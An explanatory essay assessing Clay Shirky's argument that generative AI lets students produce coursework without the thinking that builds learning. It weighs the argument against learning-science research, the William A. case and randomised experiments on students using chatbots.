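# Clay Shirky's argument that AI lets students skip the effort that produces learning

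## What does Shirky say students lose when AI does the work?

Clay Shirky, an American writer on the internet and New York University's vice provost for AI and technology in education, argues that coursework exists to make students think, and that generative AI (software such as ChatGPT, which writes text on request) lets them hand in the work without doing the thinking. He made his name with *Here Comes Everybody* (2008), on how people who find each other online can do things that used to need a formal organisation, and *Cognitive Surplus* (2010), on what people make together in their spare time. NYU's faculty profile, *Clay Shirky*, describes his view of networks as "insightful and optimistic", so he is not a habitual critic of new technology. He joined the full-time faculty in 2004, according to NYU Shanghai's *Clay Shirky*, and was already vice provost for education technologies when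 ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Since then he has spoken with hundreds of professors and students about AI, according to NYU's student newspaper, WSN. Most of what he reports about student behaviour comes from those conversations, so it is well-informed testimony but not a survey.

### The argument

Shirky (2025), in *Is AI Enhancing Education or Replacing It?*, an essay for the Chronicle of Higher Education, separates the output of a course from the experience of taking it. Output is what a student hands in. Experience is what the student does and thinks while making it. With a half-step from a later essay, the argument runs as follows:

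1. Learning comes only from what the student does and thinks.
2. An assignment is therefore valuable only because it compels the student to do and think something. Nobody needs another 1,500 words on *Hamlet*. Shirky calls the paper a MacGuffin, the film-maker's word for an object that sets a plot moving and has no importance of its own.
3. Teachers who grade writing have assumed that a student must understand a subject to write about it, and that a grade for the writing is a grade for the thought behind it. Shirky says this logic was never ironclad.
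4. Generative AI separates output from experience. A student can now produce the paper by typing a prompt, and the grade may have nothing to do with what the student learned.
5. A tool that improves the output and degrades the experience is therefore a bad trade for a student, though often a good one for a professional.

The first step in Shirky's argument comes from Herbert Simon, a Carnegie Mellon psychologist and Nobel laureate in economics who helped found AI research. In *What We Know About Learning*, a 1997 lecture to engineering teachers, Simon said that learning "takes place in the minds of students and nowhere else". He told the teachers to work out which activities would teach a skill, and only then how to get students to do them. Shirky quotes a passage from Simon that circulates in more than one form. In Shirky's version, a teacher can advance learning only by "influencing the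 student to learn", which sounds like persuasion. A University of Texas wiki has "influencing what the student does to learn", which is about arranging the work itself. The wiki's wording is closer to the lecture and to the in-person remedy Shirky later came to.

Read strictly, the first step is close to a truism, since nobody can learn on someone else's behalf. It does not say that more effort means more learning, and Simon plainly didn't think so. He praised the computer tutors that his colleague John Anderson had built for algebra and geometry, and he recommended worked examples, in which a student studies a solution step by step instead of solving the whole problem alone. But one of his stories supports Shirky's argument. His group built an animated display of a moving rod and a light beam to teach special relativity, and it threw the students "into utter confusion". When the group instead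 gave students the opening pages of Einstein's 1905 paper, they sketched their own diagrams, which Simon thought were probably better than anything on the screen.

So Shirky's argument depends on more than Simon's premise. The thinking that AI removes must also be the thinking that would have taught the student something. Shirky addresses this for written work in *I, chatbot*, in the Yale Alumni Magazine, where he says a writer used to have to decide what to include in an essay, in what order, in how much detail and in what tone. A student who asks a chatbot for the essay makes none of those decisions. This is Shirky's most specific account of what students lose, but it is about writing and applies less obviously to a practice quiz or a page of routine calculation.

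Joshua Gans, who attacks Shirky's remedy in *Blue books are a bad idea*, still accepts most of the second step. He agrees that professors set assessments because they want students to study more than they would otherwise choose to, but he adds a purpose that Shirky's "only" leaves out, which is to tell employers and the students themselves what they have learned. Gans teaches adults in a business school who are paying their own way, and he asks why he should push them. That's a fair question, but some of the students Shirky quotes sound as if they are studying less than they want to. One, apparently an NYU senior, wrote on Reddit that they could not go ten seconds without ChatGPT on an assignment and would "graduate with no retained knowledge from my major". A colleague of Shirky's collected similar but milder remarks. The students who made these comments were self-selected, and Shirky could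 check only that the Reddit poster's history fitted the claim to be an NYU student.

Few people now dispute the fourth step. The blogger Michael Leddy (2025) points to a student, interviewed by the journalist Hua Hsu, who had used the chatbot Claude to write two papers. The student got an A-minus and a B-plus but could not state the thesis of either paper. Jill Lepore (2026), in *Artificial Education*, quotes an MIT committee that raised much the same worry in August 2026: "many uses of AI deprive students of the opportunity to learn".

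### The forklift, the car and the historians

Shirky explains the argument to students with a gym analogy. He writes that handing an assignment to ChatGPT does no more for the intellect than moving a barbell with a forklift does for strength. Leddy quotes a similar line from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who compares the practice to "bringing a forklift into the weight room". The analogy works because people lift weights to get stronger, not because the barbell needs to be moved, just as the purpose of a student's paper is what the student learns by writing it.

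But the forklift comparison only covers cases in which AI does all the work. AI can also do something like correcting a lifter's form or suggesting the next exercise, which a forklift can't. Simon compared learning to sport too, but drew a different lesson. He said athletes improve because much of their training teaches them how to acquire skills, under coaches who have themselves learned to coach. On that view, a student can work hard for hours on the wrong assignment and learn little.

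An NYU professor reworded his assignments so that the AI of the day would fail at them, and his students complained that the work was too hard. One of them, asked about a problem set, said that the professor wanted them to go from point A to point B, so "why wouldn't I use a car to get there?" Shirky could reply that the professor already has the answers and nobody needs anything at point B. But the student gets a grade there, which is worth something to a person applying for jobs. When Shirky says a paper has no economic value, he is considering its value to the teacher. He concedes that grades matter to students when he describes how hard it is to tell anxious students that a tool will save them ten hours without hurting their average, and that they shouldn't use it that way.

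The student also has a point when an assignment includes work that the course is not trying to teach. Using AI for that work is as reasonable as driving to the running track. Shirky uses the car analogy to discuss calculators, saying that crediting them with higher test scores is like deciding that someone runs faster because you gave them a car.

In the Yale essay, Shirky contrasts a history class with a tyre factory. Factory workers put in effort to make tyres, but history teachers assign papers to make students put in effort, and the important output is historians. This is his best comparison, because it explains why the same software can suit one person and harm another. A psychiatrist friend of his uploads case notes and has AI write letters to insurance companies. The friend gains because the tool "reduces the amount of thought required per unit of output", and Shirky calls that same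 effect corrosive to learning.

The word "historians" also fixes a weakness in the Chronicle version, where Shirky says that the product of a course is student experience. Taken literally, that would count a miserable and useless week in the library as a success. "Historians" refers to a result, people who can do something they couldn't do before.

Students and professionals differ less sharply than the factory comparison suggests, though. People new to a job learn by doing it, and a junior psychiatrist might learn something from writing those letters. The skills a profession requires may also change. Chrysanthos Dellarocas agrees that essays and code no longer reliably show understanding, according to Boston University's summary of his argument, *When AI Can Do Everything, What Is Left to Learn?* (2026). He would respond by teaching students to frame problems, direct AI tools and judge the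 results. Those tasks still require thinking, so they are consistent with Simon's premise, but it is unclear whether someone who has never written a history paper can judge one.

### Lazy and engaged use

Shirky does not say that AI is bad for learning as such. He calls a use engaged when it supports the student's own thinking. His examples include asking for an explanation of a difficult concept, a practice quiz or a study guide, and a student who has already written a paper can ask for comments on the wording. A lazy use avoids the thinking that the assignment was meant to require. Ma (2025), in *Colleges should go 'medieval' on students to beat AI cheating*, reports the usual cases as Shirky gives them, which are having AI write the paper and skipping the reading. The general name for this is cognitive offloading, which Shirky (2026), in *Students Are Skipping the Hardest Part of Growing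 Up*, defines as using AI to reduce the thinking a task takes. (He now worries more about students who use it to avoid awkward conversations.)

Asking AI for a summary can be part of a student's work or a way to skip it. Shirky counts it as an engaged use when students want to check that a draft says what they meant. But one student quoted by his colleague uses summaries in place of the text and admits to sometimes not understanding what the text is about. A rule that bans or allows summaries would treat both uses the same way. To distinguish them, a teacher would have to know what the student did before and after asking for the summary, which a finished paper doesn't show.

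Shirky applies "lazy" to the way a student uses AI, though the word is slightly unfortunate because it sounds like a judgement on the student. In the Yale essay he says that the motive to worry about most is anxiety about the work, not laziness, and in the Chronicle he points to jobs, internships and grade averages. The same student may be engaged on one assignment and lazy on the next, which later changed his advice to professors. He told WSN that the biggest issue "is not cheating, it's learning loss". On his account, a student who has AI write a paper openly and with permission loses just as much as one who hides it.

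### William A. and the Chinese Room

Shirky's most detailed example is a boy whom court papers call William A. He graduated from a public high school in Clarksville, Tennessee, in 2024 with a grade-point average of 3.4 out of 4, but he could not read or spell his own name. Nobody diagnosed his dyslexia until eleventh grade. To write a paper, he dictated the topic into a document, pasted the words into a program such as ChatGPT, pasted the resulting paper back, and ran it through the writing software Grammarly.

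Shirky compares this with a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of instructions in English. Chinese speakers outside slide written questions under the door. The person looks up the characters and copies out the ones the book prescribes, and the people outside receive perfect answers. Searle held that the person still understands no Chinese. Shirky fears that colleges are letting students, assignment by assignment, build such rooms for themselves.

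The comparison captures the mistake of the people outside the door, who infer understanding from good output, but it fits William himself rather badly. Searle's occupant doesn't understand the messages, whereas William spoke English perfectly well. In the Tennessee Department of State's *Final Order* (2023), the administrative judge who first heard the case found that William had software read the finished papers aloud and then changed whatever "didn't sound right". (The published order omits his name, but the details match.) He lacked literacy, but that doesn't settle how much he learned about George Washington, the judge's sample topic.

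Shirky's account of the appeal is right in substance but imprecise in its details. Kethledge (2025), in *William A. v. Clarksville-Montgomery County School System*, wrote for a panel of three federal judges that William's workarounds in reading "simply did the work for him", and that the point of the education the law requires is not simply to complete assignments. This is close to Shirky's second premise. But Shirky says the school system claimed that producing the requested output was an acceptable substitute for literacy. Its lawyers made the more ordinary argument that William sat in a general classroom, kept an average above 3.0 and moved up every year.

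The court also ruled on narrower ground than Shirky suggests. Federal law requires that a child with a disability have an individual plan aimed at progress suited to that child, but it does not guarantee that the child will learn to read. William's plans called for drills in reading fluency when he had not mastered the more basic skill of matching letters to sounds. The plans did not include ChatGPT. He was able to use it because he had 24 extra hours for each assignment, which let him work at home with whatever tools he could find.

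The main difficulty for Shirky's argument is timing. He writes that the routine with ChatGPT is how a boy can get through high school with a B-plus average and near-total illiteracy. Yet William tested in the second percentile for reading fluency in 2016, and in January 2020 a special-education teacher wrote to a school psychologist, "This kid can't read." In ninth grade, almost two years before ChatGPT existed, he averaged 58 on his English tests in the first semester and failed all three in the second. He still finished the two semesters with a B and an A, because his classwork and homework averaged about 96 and teachers let students redo some assignments as often as they liked. So he was already turning in high-scoring work that did not reflect learning, with no generative AI involved. ChatGPT made that gap easier to hide in his last year and a half of school.

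William did not avoid effort either. The judge cited his routine with the chatbot as evidence of both his work ethic and his inability to read. He worked hard at the routine, but it could not have taught him to read, and he lacked instruction. After about 35 sessions with a dyslexia specialist, he had reached the second step of a twelve-step reading programme. The judge ordered 888 hours of tutoring, roughly four years at an hour each school day.

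This limits what the case shows about the students Shirky meets at NYU. They can read, and most of them could write the paper if they had to, so taking the chatbot away would at least leave the thinking to them. William couldn't have written the paper without it. But a contrast Kethledge drew in passing does apply to Shirky's students. In maths, William's accommodations helped him learn the regular curriculum, while in reading they did the work for him instead.

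## Does research on learning support the claim that effort is what teaches?

Psychologists have good evidence that some kinds of effort make people learn more, but also that a person can work hard for an hour and learn almost nothing. So it matters for Shirky's argument which kind of effort an assignment demands. His Chronicle essay borrows the best-known idea in this field, desirable difficulties, from a video by the documentary maker Joss Fong, who describes effort that works "but also kind of hurts". The psychologists who developed the idea are more selective about which difficulties help people learn.

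### Desirable difficulties

A desirable difficulty is a condition that makes study harder and slower but improves later memory or use of the material. Robert Bjork, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced the term in 1994. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) lists the main examples: varying the conditions of practice, spacing out study sessions, mixing topics instead of finishing one before starting the next, and studying by taking tests.

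They explain these effects by separating two properties of a memory. Storage strength is how firmly a piece of knowledge connects to other things the person knows. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind right now. A student's performance during a lesson depends only on retrieval strength, so it can be a poor guide to what the student will remember later. The theory also predicts that the more easily something comes to mind, the less storage strength a person gains by going over it again, so a little forgetting between sessions should help.

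The effects can be large. In one experiment that Bjork and Bjork describe, Rohrer and Taylor taught people the formulas for the volumes of several solids. A week later, people who had practised the formulas mixed together solved 63% of new problems, compared with 20% for those who had practised one formula at a time.

The Bjorks come closest to Shirky's complaint when they write that if you look up an answer you could have worked out from what you already know, "you rob yourself of a powerful learning opportunity". They wrote this more than a decade before ChatGPT, but a student who asks a chatbot for a thesis statement is doing much the same thing.

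The Bjorks write that "many difficulties are undesirable during instruction and forever after", and that a difficulty becomes undesirable when the learner lacks the knowledge or skill to meet it. In *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* (2020), they add that the best level of difficulty changes with what the learner has already learned. So their research supports asking an NYU student to write a history paper without help, but not setting the same paper for William A., who could not read.

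### Rereading and self-testing

The experiments in Roediger and Karpicke's *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006) show most clearly why the timing of a test matters. Roediger and Karpicke gave 120 undergraduates two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. Each student read both for seven minutes, then spent another seven minutes rereading one and writing down whatever they could remember of the other. The students got no feedback on their mistakes.

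On a final test five minutes later, students recalled 81% of the ideas in the passage they had reread and 75% of those in the passage they had tested themselves on. After two days, recall was higher for the self-tested passage, at 68% compared with 54%, and after a week it was still higher, at 56% compared with 42%.

In a second experiment, 180 students learned one passage over four periods, each following one of three study plans. At the end of the session, they rated from 1 to 7 how well they expected to remember the passage in a week.

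| Study plan | Times read | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after a week | Expected memory (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read in all four periods | 14.2 | 83% | 40% | 4.8 |
| Read in three, then one test | 10.3 | 78% | 56% | 4.2 |
| Read in one, then three tests | 3.4 | 71% | 61% | 4.0 |

The students who only read were the most confident, but a week later they remembered the least. They had forgotten roughly half of what they could recall at first, while those who took three tests had forgotten roughly a seventh.

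The second experiment is a flawed comparison of the methods because each reading period lasted five minutes and each test lasted ten. The students who took three tests therefore spent 35 minutes with the material, while the rereaders spent 20. The first experiment gave both methods equal time and still found a gap of 14 percentage points after a week, so extra time can't be the whole explanation.

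These results support Shirky's first step, that learning comes from what the student does and thinks, more than they support a general claim that hard work teaches. Recalling the ideas from memory is what helped, although reading a passage 14 times is also work. However, the passages were under 300 words long and the test measured only recall, which is much simpler than building an argument about *Hamlet*.

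### Students misjudge what they have learned

Shirky claims that AI can make students feel they are learning when they aren't, and he supports this with two findings from before generative AI. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) report the stronger one in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*. They randomly divided 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard into groups for two consecutive classes. In the first class, one group listened to a polished lecture in which the instructor solved sample problems. The other group tried the same problems in small teams, while an instructor walked round to help, and then saw the same solutions. The groups swapped methods for the next class, which covered a new topic. In each class, both groups had the same handouts and slides.

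At the end of each class, the students rated how much they had learned and then took a 12-question test. In the active classes they scored 0.46 standard deviations higher, enough to move a typical student from the middle of the lecture group to about the 68th percentile. Yet they rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. In later interviews, 15 of 17 students called the active classes disjointed, and 14 described frustration or confusion. They had taken the discomfort of working on hard problems as a sign that the class was failing. Because the test came straight after class, the study doesn't show how much either group remembered a week later.

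The other finding Shirky cites is about lecturers. Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students a five-minute video of either a smooth speaker or one who avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. According to a summary by Deslauriers and colleagues, students who saw the poor speaker expected to remember less but remembered just as much. *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, by Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, reports the same pattern for a lecture of about half an hour.

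Later work has complicated that result. In *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020) tried to repeat the 2013 experiment, which Miko Wilford had helped to run. In three experiments, the smooth lecturer again raised students' confidence, but students also remembered more. A clear explanation can therefore improve learning as well as confidence. In both studies, students' confidence followed the smoothness of the presentation, whether or not they had learned more.

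Students don't always undervalue active classes, though Shirky's "regularly" might suggest that they do. The Harvard result also appears in *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, where 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group work agreed that they had learned a great deal, against 77% in classes with little. But medical students in a randomised trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that people with a degree and a year of medical school may be better judges of their own learning. The Harvard data are consistent with this, since students who began with more knowledge of physics had a more accurate feeling of learning. If so, beginners are the most likely to misjudge how much they have learned.

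It is less clear whether teachers can correct the mistake by explaining it. In a separate physics course, an instructor gave a 20-minute talk on how misleading the feeling of learning can be. By the end of the semester, 75% of the students said the talk had made them feel more favourable towards active learning. This is weak evidence against Shirky's claim that telling students does not change what they do, because the course had no comparison group and the students had to do the active work whatever they thought of it. Bjork and Bjork, writing about students who do have a choice, call persuading people a major challenge. They wrote in 2020 that they had once believed, "somewhat naively", that showing people the benefits of desirable difficulties would be enough to make them adopt the methods.

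### Working memory and worked examples

In a New York Times essay that Gans quotes, Shirky defines learning as "a change in long-term memory." *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, 2006) defines it in almost the same words, but its conclusion complicates the case for hard assignments.

Kirschner and colleagues begin with research on chess, some of it by Herbert Simon and William Chase. After a glance at a position from a real game, strong players can reconstruct it far better than beginners can, but they do no better than beginners when the pieces are placed at random. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that experts rely on a huge store of familiar patterns in long-term memory, and that teaching should aim to build that store.

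New information has to pass through working memory, where conscious thinking takes place. Working memory holds perhaps seven new items, or as few as four, and loses nearly all of them within 30 seconds unless the person rehearses them. Someone who is also manipulating the items may hold only two or three. These limits disappear for familiar material, which is why a problem that overwhelms a beginner can be easy for an expert.

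A beginner with an unfamiliar problem must keep the goal in mind, remember what they have tried and search for a next step. According to Kirschner and colleagues, this search uses the working memory the student needs for learning. A student can work hard at it for a long time and learn very little, even though the effort feels productive.

Students can instead study worked examples, as Simon recommended. *Putting Students on the Path to Learning* (Clark, Kirschner and Sweller, 2012) reports that researchers in the 1980s found that algebra students learned more from studying worked examples than from solving equivalent problems. Other researchers have repeated the result many times, including on test problems that differ from the ones students practised.

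Clark and colleagues cite a review of about 70 studies in which weaker students learned more with more guidance and stronger students learned more with less. In several experiments, weaker students scored lower after a lightly guided lesson than they had before it. Weaker students who chose less guidance and stronger students who chose more tended to enjoy the lessons but learn less from them.

None of this contradicts Simon's premise, because a student has to think about a worked example to learn from it. Clark and colleagues point out that someone can think hard while reading or listening, and that a busy student may not be thinking about the subject at all. They also want practice to follow the explanation, with help fading as skill grows. But their theory undercuts the idea that making the work easier must make it less educational. A beginner who is stuck on a problem set might learn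 more by studying a full solution from a chatbot, and then trying a similar problem alone, than by staying stuck. Shirky's "engaged" uses already include asking for explanations, so he can accept this. The gym analogy fits it badly, though, because watching someone else lift weights doesn't build strength.

Gans used Shirky's definition of learning against him, objecting that cramming for exams hardly changes long-term memory. He is right about cramming. Bjork and Bjork say that students who study all night can later recall little of what they could recall right afterward. But the objection applies more to one large final exam than to frequent small exams, which Roediger and Karpicke expect would lead students to spread out their studying.

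### Trying first and failing

Other researchers think beginners should attempt a problem before anyone explains it, even if they will probably fail. The learning scientist Manu Kapur calls this productive failure. According to a summary for teachers by the American education association ISTE+ASCD (2026), Kapur found that students who try, fail and then get instruction outperform those who receive the answer first, especially when they must apply the idea to a new situation.

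The disagreement is partly about how mistakes affect memory. Clark and colleagues warn that a student who arrives at a wrong answer is likely to remember it even after seeing the right one. Bjork and Bjork cite experiments in which people who took a test they were bound to fail learned more from studying afterward.

The Harvard physics experiment compared nearly these two sequences. The lecture group watched the instructor solve each problem, while the active group tried each problem before seeing the same solution. The active group did better, which is hard to reconcile with the 2012 article's advice that teachers should not ask novices to discover any essential content. But the active students had guidance from a handout of key equations and from an instructor, whose explanations took up about half the class. They were also twelve weeks into a physics course and had good preparation from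 school, so they weren't the kind of beginners Kirschner worries about.

Sweller, Kirschner and Clark (2007) replied to defenders of problem-based learning that making a student discover a solution always reduces guidance compared with presenting it. That is true during the attempt, but the student may get the guidance two minutes later. Much of the disagreement seems to be about how soon the explanation comes and whether the student knows enough to make a sensible attempt. A student working alone on a take-home problem set may have neither a prompt explanation nor enough knowledge, so the situation is a poor example of productive failure.

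### Productive struggle and wasted effort

Teachers often call the useful kind of effort productive struggle, a term from education research. Times Higher Education's *The imperative for productive struggle* (2026) recommends designing assessments to encourage it, because AI can give students an "illusion of mastery". Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on education technology, reports that the educator Dean Shareski responded to one of Shirky's posts by saying that he had been promoting productive struggle "as a primary goal of school".

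EdSurge's *As a Tool of Productivity, AI Can Make the Effort to Learn* (2026) illustrates the difference between productive and unproductive struggle. The writer's father built economic models on a computer that read punched cards. One wrong hole stopped the program, and he had to spend another night in the computer lab. The writer calls this unproductive struggle because it was unavoidable and added nothing to his father's understanding. The productive struggle was deciding which variables belonged in the model, how to represent the economy over time and what the results meant.

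By that standard, effort teaches when it goes into the thing the student is trying to learn. The experiments suggest that the student must also know enough to have a chance of succeeding and find out fairly soon what went wrong. Recalling a text from memory qualifies, as does attempting a physics problem before seeing the solution. Rereading the same page repeatedly mostly doesn't, and neither does searching blindly for a method that nobody has taught. Writing as Shirky describes it, in which the student decides what to include and in what order, involves the useful kind of effort, while formatting footnotes is closer to the kind that teaches little. But none of these experiments set students a full essay, so the case for essays rests on their resemblance to tasks that psychologists have tested.

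Downes also thinks today's teachers can't easily imagine what will be hard for students who have AI, and that students will have to find that out for themselves. He may be right about professional work, but a first-year student still has to learn things a chatbot can do easily, much as children still learn to add.

### The calculator comparison

Shirky compares the debate over students' use of AI to the 1970s debate over calculators. He says schoolteachers still ban calculators while children are learning arithmetic, and that relying on them too much damages number sense. He mentions several pieces of research, but none quite establishes that calculators cause this damage.

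In one experiment, researchers programmed a calculator to give wrong answers. Four in ten students accepted its answer that a woman born in 1945 was 114 in 1994, when she would have been 48 or 49. This is good evidence that people trust a machine without checking it. It doesn't show that using calculators had made the students worse at arithmetic. Showing that would require comparing them with similar students who had used calculators less.

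Shirky also says that Johns Hopkins students who had used calculators heavily at school got worse maths grades in college. This correlation has at least two possible explanations. Calculators may have weakened the students' skills, or students who already found maths difficult may have used calculators more.

Shirky uses the car analogy to dismiss much of the opposing evidence for relying on improved test scores. That objection is sound only when students use calculators during the test, because a test without them measures what students can do themselves. Judging calculators fairly requires results from unaided tests, and Shirky cites none.

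Oakley, Johnston and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Memory Paradox* that calculators and ChatGPT can both cut short the retrieval and error correction that build lasting memory. They note that knowing you can ask an AI about photosynthesis is different from remembering how plants turn sunlight into energy. They share Shirky's worry about tools and, like Kirschner, are equally critical of teaching that leaves students to discover things for themselves. Their suggestion that such tools and teaching have helped to lower IQ scores in several rich countries is much more speculative, since many other things changed over the same decades.

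The teachers' rule that Shirky mentions may be the most useful part of the comparison with calculators. A child who is learning to multiply needs to do the multiplying, but a physics student loses little by using a calculator, because the course is about something else. Calculator users still have to decide which calculation to do, whereas students can leave that decision to a chatbot too, so the rule is harder to apply to AI.

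## Do students who use AI learn less, and do they notice?

Students who let AI answer practice questions often do worse when they later have to work alone, though some experiments have found no loss and a few have found a gain. Shirky cites three studies of AI in his Chronicle essay. Two found some loss of learning, and the third did not measure learning.

### The Turkish maths experiment

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, shows the clearest loss of learning. They studied nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam with questions that closely matched the practice.

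The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to different kinds of help during the practice period. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4 but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had also given GPT Tutor the correct answer to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

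| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

In relative terms, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. This is what Shirky means by output separating from experience. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought the GPT Base classes were well ahead, but by the end of the same session they were behind. Because scores were low to begin with, the 17% drop is only about five points out of 100. In a simpler comparison that the researchers had planned in advance, it was 3.5 points.

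Shirky quotes the finding that students did worse once they lost access to GPT-4, but he omits the researchers' statement, two sentences later in the same abstract, that GPT Tutor's safeguards largely removed the harm. The researchers changed the paper's title to *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* when they published it in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025.

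Practice scores more than doubled with GPT Tutor, but the students did no better on the exam than those who had used a textbook. Staff also watched the room during the experiment to stop students from opening other websites, while a student at home can switch to a chatbot that simply gives the answer.

The harm seems to have come from copying rather than from learning faulty methods. GPT Base got the practice problems right only 51% of the time, but Bastani and colleagues found no evidence that its reasoning errors on a practice problem hurt students on the matching exam question. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although high-school students should be able to catch bad arithmetic. Students' most common message was "What is the answer?" Newer models make far fewer mistakes at this level, so copying from them produces more correct answers.

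### The other two studies Shirky cites

Shirky says that students with access to a language model overestimate how much they have learned. He doesn't name his source, but it is almost certainly *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024), because his wording nearly matches a sentence in it. The researchers taught students basic Python programming in a laboratory for 45 minutes, gave ChatGPT to a randomly chosen group, and then set a 20-question test without it.

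Across two experiments with 176 students, those who had ChatGPT improved slightly more than those who didn't, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. But they rated their learning about a third of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than their improvement would predict. Shirky reports this overconfidence but doesn't mention that the experiments found no loss of learning.

Lehmann and colleagues did find a learning loss outside the laboratory, among 113 students in two graduate programming courses at a Dutch university. They compared each student's homework with code that ChatGPT wrote for the same questions. Students whose earlier answers looked more like ChatGPT's got lower grades on later questions, and the result held when the researchers looked only at differences caused by ChatGPT outages. This method could detect students who handed in ChatGPT's solutions, but not those who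 asked it for explanations.

By accident, the laboratory computers blocked copying and pasting in the first experiment but not in the second. When students could paste, the average number of messages each sent to ChatGPT rose from 4.5 to 7.7, and the share of messages that asked for a solution rose from 42% to 64%. Students sent 42% of these requests before trying the problem. Those who could paste also got through 1.7 more practice questions than the ChatGPT users who couldn't. But among students who had covered the same amount of material, those who could paste answered 1.4 fewer test questions correctly.

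On the same measure, requests for explanations were associated with higher test scores and requests for solutions with lower ones. This is close to Shirky's distinction between engaged and lazy use, and he could have used it more. The evidence is only suggestive, because students chose what to ask for and because ChatGPT itself affected how much material they covered. Students who began with the least knowledge gained the least from ChatGPT, which fits the older finding that beginners need the most guidance.

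The remaining study Shirky cites has little to do with students. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a project of Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, surveyed 319 people who use AI at work and collected 936 examples of how they use it. People who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who had more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey can't show whether trust in AI makes people think less or whether they trust it with tasks that need little thought. Thinking less about a routine letter may also be sensible, as Shirky accepts in the case of his psychiatrist friend. The results also depend on people's reports of their own thinking, so they are awkward evidence for Shirky, who argues that people misjudge their own thinking.

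### Experiments with an ordinary chatbot

Other researchers have since given people a general AI assistant, let them use it as they liked and then tested them without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews most of this work. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments. AI raised people's scores on maths and reading tasks while they had it, but afterwards they did worse on their own and persisted less. The lower persistence may matter more than the lower scores, because a student who gives up early on later problems loses the chance to learn from them too.

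Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked professional software engineers to learn an unfamiliar code library. The engineers who had AI scored lower on a quiz about the library and didn't finish the work significantly faster. Barcaui (2025) gave undergraduates in Brazil a surprise test more than six weeks after they had studied with or without ChatGPT, and those who had used ChatGPT scored lower. Contractor and Reyes (2026) supervised their participants and found the opposite, with AI users scoring higher on a test taken without AI.

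| Experiment | People | When the unaided test came | AI users compared with people who had no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehmann and colleagues | 176 | Same session | No significant difference |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 | Soon after | 0.42 standard deviations lower |
| Shen and Tamkin | Not given in Fan's review | Soon after | 17% lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Soon after, and again a week later | 0.27 standard deviations higher, with most of the gain lasting the week |
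| Barcaui | 120 | 45 days later | 57.5% correct, against 68.5% |

What people asked the AI to do is a better guide to why the results differ than the length of the delay before testing. Barcaui's test came latest and showed a clear loss, but Contractor and Reyes found a gain that mostly survived a week. Their gains went mainly to people who had the assistant explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their gains without it. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and saw a similar division between engineers who delegated the work and those who stayed involved in it.

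Fan points out a weakness in all these comparisons. The participants chose how to use the AI, and a keen student is probably more likely both to ask for an explanation and to learn the material anyway.

Yizhou Fan and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to Shirky's own example of the college paper, in which 117 students worked on essays. Those with ChatGPT wrote better essays, but they gained no more knowledge than the others and were no better at applying it elsewhere. They also spent less effort checking their own work, which the researchers call metacognitive laziness. The experiment doesn't show that these students learned less, since the researchers detected no difference in knowledge in either direction. The experimental evidence of harm is therefore weaker for essays than for maths and programming.

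### AI that makes students do the thinking

Random assignment can separate the effect of a kind of help from differences between the students who choose it. Bastani and colleagues used it to compare GPT Base, which gave answers, with GPT Tutor, which gave hints, and found that the hints did less harm. In other trials, AI that withheld the answer has produced learning gains.

Kestin and colleagues ran one of these trials in physics classes at Harvard. As Lehmann and colleagues summarise it, students learned more from an AI tutor with safeguards against requests for solutions than from traditional active-learning classes. In the earlier Harvard experiment, which Greg Kestin also helped to run, active classes had beaten a polished lecture, so the tutor did better than a method that is already good. In another trial, which Fan describes, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise empathic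 communication while an AI evaluated their attempts and guided them. Most of the skills measured improved by about one standard deviation.

When students use AI may matter as much as the kind of help they get from it. *The Death of the University Degree* (Hendrick, 2026) describes an experiment by Wong and Qiu in which some participants had to come up with their own solutions before they could consult ChatGPT. On a later task without ChatGPT, they did better than everyone else, including people who had worked alone. People who had used ChatGPT freely did no better than those who had never had it. This resembles the earlier finding that students learn more from an explanation if they have attempted the problem first.

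Making students do more of the thinking doesn't always work. Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) spent a semester giving 329 students different kinds of AI feedback. Students who got direct advice had roughly three times the odds of revising their work as those who got only prompts to reflect. Novices often did not know what to do with the prompts. A mixture of advice and prompts worked best, with 27.5% revising. Revising is a step towards learning, but it doesn't prove that students learned.

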